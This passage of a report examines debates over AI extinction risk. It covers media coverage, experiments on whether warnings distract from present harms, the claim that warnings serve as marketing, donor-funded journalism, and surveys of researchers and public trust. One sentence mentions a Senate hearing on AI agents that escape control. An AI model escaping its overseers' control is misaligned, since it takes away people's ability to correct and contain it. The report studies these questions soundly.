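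Their findings on sources are compatible, since three-quarters of the American articles cited someone from business and only eight of the 208 cited an activist. Nielsen also mentions the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who complains of an "AI panic" in which journalists give extinction too much prominence. Allaham and colleagues' figures suggest that extinction was a small part of the coverage up to 2024, though a few frightening headlines may reach more people than a larger number of dull ones.

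### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the ethics researchers' complaint that these narratives draw attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about extinction, another about present harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

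Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably reduce their concern about present harms, which they considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read.

One result did suggest that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in their third and largest experiment and found a rise of 0.11, which could easily have been chance. If the warnings had distracted people, the fall would probably have appeared again.

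The experiments are good evidence about individual readers but weaker evidence about institutions. Survey respondents can rate every risk highly, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so one risk can crowd out another even if nobody worries less about either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Months of alarming news may also affect people differently from a few headlines.

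### Do social media posts bring citations?

Academics who promote their papers online may hope for citations as well as readers. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) compared AI papers shared by two popular accounts on Twitter, now X, with similar papers they had not shared. The median shared paper had two to three times as many citations as the median unshared one. But the people running these accounts choose papers that look important, and researchers would probably have cited many of them anyway.

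Experiments can remove this selection by choosing at random which papers to promote. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, Luc and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 112 papers on heart and chest surgery into two groups and had a network of surgeons tweet about the papers in one group. After a year, the promoted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations and the others 0.7.

In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch et al., 2024), life scientists with large followings tweeted about 110 randomly chosen papers and compared each with four others from the same journal and month. People downloaded the promoted papers more, but after three years those papers had only 7–12% more citations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

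Neither experiment covered AI, where papers spread faster and social media may matter more. Still, the contrast suggests that selection explains a good part of the gap Weissburg and colleagues found. Researchers may choose eye-catching topics anyway if they believe publicity works, much as students try to publish papers because they believe universities count them.

### The argument that warnings are marketing

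Some critics say that AI companies benefit from warning that their own technology could destroy humanity. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) uses the term "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

In 2019 OpenAI said that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release, then released it anyway, and the predicted harm did not occur. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* compares this with Anthropic's decision in 2026 to let only a few companies use its Mythos model. But the column also calls Anthropic's evidence "unsettling", because Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems.

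In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Companies' leaders or staff warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The warnings make the technology seem extremely powerful.
3. People who believe this are more likely to buy it or invest in it.
4. The companies gain more from this than they lose when the warnings alarm voters and lawmakers.
5. The companies encourage the warnings because of that gain.

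Many critics don't go as far as the last premise. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, but also thinks the risks can be real. The *Jacobin* article also accepts that the Anthropic researchers who raised the alarm in September were sincere.

Fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, years before it had a product to advertise, so the fear is less likely to have begun as a sales technique. But investors may prefer founders who believe they are building the most powerful technology in history, and many people with that belief are also afraid of it. If so, this preference could fill the industry with sincere people whose warnings happen to be useful to their companies, without anyone planning a campaign.

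### Staff who speak and staff who stay quiet

Mowshowitz objects that companies discourage their employees from giving such warnings. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published interviews about extinction with people from AI companies, most of them former employees. According to Mowshowitz, current staff face cultural pressure to stay quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company trying to spread fear would not discourage its staff from speaking, and its most worried employees would not keep resigning in order to talk.

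The *Jacobin* article describes nearly the opposite. It says Anthropic approved a public statement by Evan Hubinger, one of its scientists, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic permits some people to speak and discourages others.

Companies often control what their staff say about products, so silence among employees is compatible with chief executives using warnings as marketing. That silence is less consistent with the idea that companies welcome every warning. When Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where he had worked on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, he said that AI was already progressing too fast. Google lost an engineer and gained little from the publicity.

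People who resign from AI companies and warn about AI risk can benefit from doing so. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, though it adds that these rewards don't invalidate the warnings. It also argues that the warnings are bad marketing for the companies. Few people who leave become famous, so for most the reward is probably smaller than the salary and shares they give up.

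### Do warnings attract investors?

*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reports some support among financial analysts for the marketing argument. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments must spend money on AI to defend themselves. He thought a company would want this publicity before selling shares. Others were less sure. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that some people feared the government would respond by taking a stake in the companies, and an analyst at S&P said that the end of civilisation didn't come up in meetings.

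The stock market gave a mixed answer on 14 September, the first trading day after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* reports the day's closing prices in the United States:

| Shares | Change |
|---|---|
| Index of chip makers | Down 5.9% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Each up 2% or more |
| CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company | Up 14% |
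| S&P 500, an index of large companies | Down 0.5% |

Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) describes large falls elsewhere too, including up to 13.2% at the Japanese investor SoftBank. Chip makers would sell less if AI companies slowed down. The rise in cybersecurity shares fits Singh's point that danger makes people spend, but it benefited CrowdStrike rather than the companies that gave the warning. Investors were reacting to the call for a slowdown as well as the warning, and also to higher oil prices and interest rates.

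OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so their share prices can't be used to settle the question. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, with a prospectus that warned of existential risks to humanity. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) explains that the law requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong. Investors bought the shares despite the warning, possibly because Anthropic's revenue was growing rapidly.

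It is also hard to show that talk of extinction caused the earlier boom. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that ChatGPT's success more likely caused both the investment and the fear. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risk and so has an interest in this answer. But the surge in investment and most of the public warnings came after ChatGPT, which supports the paper's explanation.

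### Do warnings alarm voters?

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (March 2026), Smith compared AI companies to someone selling a microwave that might kill the customer. Polls in September suggest that the public was alarmed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% said that slowing down AI would be good and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but not stop.

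The polls can't show how much of this alarm came from the warnings, because news of the Hugging Face attack was spreading at the same time. Opinion may also have moved less than the headlines suggest. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of people who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September sample was 1,277 people, and if the August sample was about the same size, the three-point rise could be chance.

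The importance of AI to voters changed more clearly. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that it had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, although AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. Around the same time, several senators asked for stricter liability and new laws at a Senate hearing on AI agents that escape control.

A warning could therefore help a company with investors and hurt it with voters. Suppose a warning adds 1% to the value of a $1 trillion company, a gain of $10 billion. If the warning also makes a law that would cost the company $300 billion five percentage points more likely, the expected loss is $15 billion, and the company would have done better to keep quiet. If the law would cost only $100 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion, and the company gains overall. Nobody knows the real figures, so the fourth premise of the marketing argument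 remains unproven.

An experiment could test part of the marketing argument. Researchers could show people the same warning, attributed to a company's chief executive, a professor or a campaigner, and then ask business managers whether they would buy the company's product and voters whether they would support a law to restrict it. If the chief executive's warning made managers more willing to buy but didn't increase voters' support for the law, the argument would be much stronger.

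### Critics and advocates need audiences too

People who dismiss the risk also compete for attention. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls the warnings self-promotion. The article appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a campaign group that asks readers for donations. Jones complains, fairly, that journalists repeat round numbers without asking for evidence. But he says that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. A month later, METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is evidence of recursive self-improvement, though not of the runaway process that some people fear.

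A headline can be more certain than the article below it. Marcus (2026) rejects the idea of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. In the post, but not the headline, he also defends the researcher who resigned from Anthropic against false claims about his career and says that some of the researcher's warning is true.

Advocates and worried researchers are similarly tempted to sound certain, because "the chance of extinction is 10%" is easier to repeat than "nobody knows". *Big Technology* calls such percentages guesswork that only looks mathematical. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* also doubts the numbers, but warns that critics who immediately dismiss the danger may be relying too much on their existing distrust of the industry.

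Everyone in this debate can gain an audience, so having one is little evidence of whether someone is right. It is more informative when people tell their own supporters something unwelcome. Marcus did this when he defended a researcher whose main claim he rejects, and *Jacobin* did it when it accepted that employees of a company it attacks were sincere.

### Journalism that donors pay for

Most news outlets depend on readers or advertisers, but donors pay for some reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporters through grants and fellowships and publishes Transformer, whose article on undisclosed political donors was cited earlier in this report. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Kevin Bass, who accused METR of depending on Anthropic's success, also alleged that this network of donors was paying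 for alarming journalism.

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) sets out rules that answer part of this criticism:

- Donors don't choose stories or review them before publication.
- Transformer discloses the relationship when it reports on a donor or interviews someone who works for one.
- Staff can't own shares in companies they cover, or funds that specialise in AI.
- Reporters can't directly cover a company if they have a significant conflict of interest, such as a spouse who works there.
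- The publication accepts no advertising or sponsorship.

These rules are stricter about money than about friendship, which reporters don't have to disclose. They may also not cover indirect links. Good Ventures, which provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, owns shares in Anthropic, but the disclosure rule mentions only stories about donors or interviews with their staff. Readers of a story about Anthropic might not learn of the connection.

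The rules can prevent a donor from changing a story, but not from choosing to fund a publication that already shares the donor's views. Transformer openly states that AI may soon transform society and could pose large-scale risks, so a donor who agrees can fund it and never need to interfere. Readers can at least take this stated view into account, which is harder with a newspaper that relies on industry sources without mentioning it.

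Transformer's article on political donations criticised AI safety groups for not naming their donors. This is some evidence that the publication is independent, but one article can't show how it usually behaves. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing reporters' work before and during a Tarbell fellowship with the work of colleagues at the same outlets who had no fellowship. Coders who didn't know who had funded each article could record its tone, its sources and the risks it covered. If fellows began to write more about extinction, that would not be a fault if the danger were real, so the coders could also check whether the fellows' articles were less accurate.

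## Surveys and interviews: what researchers report and whom the public trusts

Several researchers have asked people working on AI what they believe influences them, which donor lists and citation counts don't show. Other researchers have asked the public which institutions it trusts with AI.

### How academics deal with industry

For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics between May 2022 and March 2023. They belonged to six university research networks that described their focus as AI, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia.

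Much of the pressure to work with companies came from governments and universities. National funders wanted research with "impact", which in practice meant applied work with partners outside academia. An academic's promotion or a network's funding could depend on arranging such partnerships. Academics without secure jobs also expected to move between universities and companies, so they had another reason to stay on good terms with industry. This complicates the counts of who funds research, because an academic who needed a company partner to win a government grant would appear in them as publicly funded.

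Some academics had changed their research to suit universities and funders. One said that, given a free choice, "I'd look more like a traditional humanities scholar", but had built a career the university would recognise and funders would support. Another described humanities researchers rebranding themselves as specialists in AI ethics because there was a little money in it. Others resisted by arguing for a broader definition of AI, or kept their projects and described them in terms companies would like.

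Berman and colleagues also think some academics had absorbed the companies' way of thinking, since these academics wanted their methods to work at "scale" and in many settings. This is weaker evidence than the admissions about careers, because scientists valued general results long before technology companies existed. The interviews show what kinds of pressure exist but not how common they are, partly because some participants recruited others.

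### Safety researchers on their own field

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked what mistakes their field had made. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although worries about safety had helped motivate the founding of all three. Three said the field was too close to these companies, citing conflicts of interest and contracts that restrict what staff can say.

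Holly Elmore, one of the 17, suspected that people in the field had favoured technical solutions partly because they enjoyed technical work. Richard Ngo pointed out that AI safety groups raise money, seek influence in companies and governments, and keep some information secret. People who only wanted power would do the same, so outsiders can't easily tell whether to believe the stated motives.

Most of these comments are about other people's motives, which critics can misjudge. McLean also warns that the counts are minimums, because he did not raise every subject with everyone. Three people complained about closeness to companies, but the other 14 did not necessarily disagree.

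### What AI researchers worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI preprints since 2020. Within a month 7,595 had started the survey, which is the 7.6% response rate they report. Of those, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Of the researchers analysed, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

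In the survey, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call this result a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers.

The answers suggest that few AI researchers have extinction as their main worry. The low response rate probably doesn't explain this. If those researchers were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be only about 7%. But someone whose main worry is jobs may also think extinction is quite likely. Another 4.0% of answers fell into a separate category for alignment and control, and worries about extinction and about alignment and control could together be about as common as worries about jobs. The survey also predates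 the alarm of September 2026.

People who design surveys have their own views. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey in which an organisation concerned with existential risk asked 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction. Such a question makes people think about extinction, but a survey that asks only for their main worry doesn't record any of their others.

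A majority of those surveyed in 2024 agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. About two-thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. University and company researchers gave similar answers to many questions, but differed on some:

| Answer | University researchers | Company researchers |
|---|---|---|
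| Hype is the main worry | 4% | 7% |
| Job losses are the main worry | 7% | 9% |
| Environmental damage is the main worry | 2% | 0% |
| Companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work | 47% | 43% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. Company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

Respondents' views differed more by what they believed about the future than by who employed them. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable and 10% of those who did not. The survey did not define artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

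In 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States for Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, according to the report's chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

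### Why university and company researchers might disagree

At least three things could produce such a gap:

- **Self-selection.** People who distrust AI companies may not apply to work for them. The job then changes nobody's mind.
- **The workplace's influence.** Salaries, shares and friendly colleagues may make people think better of their employer.
- **Better information.** Company researchers may have seen safeguards, or problems, that outsiders know nothing about.

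Outsiders should give company researchers' opinions extra weight if those opinions reflect better information, and less weight if they reflect the workplace's influence.

Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by following people who change jobs. Suppose 60% of university researchers and 40% of company researchers distrust AI companies, and 100 people move from universities to companies. If 40 distrusted AI companies before the move and 40 still do a year later, self-selection explains the gap. If 60 did before the move and only 40 do a year later, the new job changed their minds, either by influencing them or by giving them new information.

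To tell whether employees trust their company because of what they know or because working there influences them, researchers need people who can see inside the company but don't depend on it for pay. METR's staff at Anthropic come close. If their confidence in the company rose to match that of its employees, inside knowledge would be a more likely explanation, although friendships made in the office could have the same effect.

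The existing surveys questioned each person once, so they can't show which of the three explanations is right. The result on hype fits fairly well with company researchers having better information, since they can compare the advertising with the product and have little to gain from saying that AI is oversold. The result on the environment fits all three explanations, and only about 50 people in the whole survey named the environment as their main worry.

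### Who is responsible and who is exposed

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on who should deal with AI's risks and who would suffer from them. A team at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study, which ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated seven types of actor on 24 risks, using scales from 1 to 5.

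Vulnerability had two parts: how much an actor interacts with AI or depends on it, and how badly the actor would suffer if the risk became real. Responsibility had three:

- obligation, or how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk
- capability, or whether it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence, or how much it contributes to the harm

The experts rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave the affected public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. General-purpose AI developers typically got 4 or 5 for responsibility and 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for responsibility. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, calls this mismatch between vulnerability and responsibility a "responsibility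 gap".

In other industries, too, the people harmed by an accident are normally not the ones responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers suffer when a plane crashes, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing crashes. Saeri and colleagues, like Askell and colleagues, argue that the regulation and liability that encourage care in other industries are weaker in AI.

The experts considered competition between developers a serious danger in itself. On average, they put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 7% if they took practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, though the financial threshold is a much lower bar.

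One weakness is that each expert gave a single rating for all three parts of responsibility. Suppose an expert would give a regulator 5 for obligation, 2 for capability and 2 for causal influence, and a company 1, 4 and 4. Both average 3, but the regulator needs more staff and the company needs a legal duty. A high rating also doesn't mean the experts expected an actor to behave responsibly.

The panel may have been unusually worried. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey, and other participants volunteered through a public form. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis. A bank that uses AI could benefit if developers were held responsible. The bank would have had trouble steering 272 anonymous experts, but its review could have affected which categories they rated. The survey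 had no separate categories for universities, campaign groups or evaluators.

### Whom the public trusts

The broadest recent comparison comes from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The survey asked how much confidence people had in five kinds of institution "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". KPMG (2025) gives these results:

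| Institution | Advanced economies: high confidence | Advanced economies: low confidence | Emerging economies: high confidence | Emerging economies: low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 50% | 15% | 58% | 12% |
| Healthcare institutions | 41% | 22% | 47% | 20% |
| Big technology companies | 30% | 36% | 55% | 16% |
| Other commercial organisations | 23% | 40% | 39% | 25% |
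| Government | 26% | 42% | 39% | 35% |

The rest had moderate confidence. Universities came first in both groups of countries, but in emerging economies big technology companies were close behind. More than 90% of people in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in these companies, compared with 46% in New Zealand. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the survey was online and that its Nigerian participants, for example, were more urban and better educated than the population.

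Three newer surveys cover only the United States. Fathom (2025), a group that favours new approaches to governing AI, asked whom people trusted to govern it. Pew Research Center asked how confident people were in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports the national percentages from the Pew survey. The polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults whether they trusted each of 16 groups to use AI responsibly (Laughlin, *The AI Trust Report*, 2026).

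| Survey | Date | Measure | Universities or experts | Companies | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom | August–September 2025 | Share who trust | 56% (independent experts) | 50% | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Share with little or no confidence | not asked | 59% | 67% |
| Laughlin | May 2026 | Share who trust minus share who don't | −3 (schools and universities) | −14 (AI companies) | −28 |

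People trusted the federal government least in all three surveys, although the surveys asked about different tasks. People may trust a university to use AI sensibly without wanting it to govern anyone else. Even small changes in wording may matter. Stanford HAI cites two surveys from spring 2025, in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly" and 44% to do so "effectively". The polling companies also used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

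Trust also differs by party. In early 2026 Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, which reversed the earlier pattern. Republicans also trusted AI brands more. On average, the share of Republicans who trusted a brand was 19 percentage points higher than the share who didn't, compared with 11 points among Democrats.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and found that 52% supported industry funding for AI research and 47% supported federal funding. Among Republicans, 53% supported industry funding and 45% federal funding; among Democrats, 57% and 54% did. Some people may trust universities more than companies and still prefer that companies, rather than taxpayers, pay for research.

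None of these surveys included questions about campaign groups or evaluators such as METR. The nearest evidence is a question in the global survey about what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. In that survey, 74% of respondents said they would be more willing if an independent third party checked the system, the lowest share for any of the eight safeguards listed. The share was 86% for having the right to keep their data out of the system.

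### Trust and trustworthiness

Polls measure how much people trust an institution, which may differ from how much it deserves that trust. They would also be good evidence of trustworthiness if respondents had watched how each institution behaved, but few have. In the global survey, 83% of people didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their own country. Laughlin reports that about three-quarters of Americans were unfamiliar with Anthropic or had no opinion of it. A larger sample would make the estimates of trust more precise, but respondents would be no better informed.

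Changes in trust don't seem to follow safety decisions closely. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised. Over the year from April 2025, Gemini's net trust rose by six points in the United States, the most of any leading AI brand. Anthropic's rose by 1.4 points over the same period, during which the company dropped its promise to pause. Most people had probably heard of neither event and were judging the products or the companies' general image.

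Reputation can also outlast a change in conduct. Universities have earned public confidence over generations, in many subjects besides AI. If publication pressure made this year's AI research less reliable, the public might not find out for years. Low trust is an equally poor guide to conduct. When Democrats and Republicans swap opinions of the government's competence, they may be reacting to who is in power more than to what regulators have done.

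Officials and customers are more likely to act on a warning from someone they trust, so an untrustworthy institution with a good reputation can do more damage than one people already doubt.

### Why people misreport their motives

Researchers know much more than the public about their own incentives, but they have reasons not to be fully candid about them. Few scientists like to say that they chose a topic for money. Employees may fear that their managers will work out who wrote an anonymous answer, especially in a small team. Others may blame their employer or funder for choices they would have made anyway.

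People can also be influenced without noticing, and even a truthful answer can mislead. If a company hires only researchers who already think its products are safe, they can honestly say that working there has not changed their views. Surveys of current staff miss people who left in disagreement or were never hired.

A better survey would ask about events instead of motives. It could ask whether anyone had requested a change to a paper's conclusions in the past two years, who requested it, and what happened next. It could also ask which project people would choose if they had five years of guaranteed funding, so that researchers could compare the answers with people's current work. It would include former employees and question the same people again after they changed jobs.

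For sensitive questions, researchers could use a method called randomised response. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer yes, whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what an individual's yes means, but the overall share is easy to work out. If p is the share of people who have withheld an unwelcome finding, then

share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5p

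If 60% answer yes, p is 20%. The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 participants, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

Researchers could also improve public surveys by asking the same question about universities, companies, non-profits and regulators, and by asking what people know about each. They could then give a random half of the participants a short, accurate account of how one company had kept or broken its safety promises. If both halves trust the company equally, its reputation probably depends on something other than its safety record.
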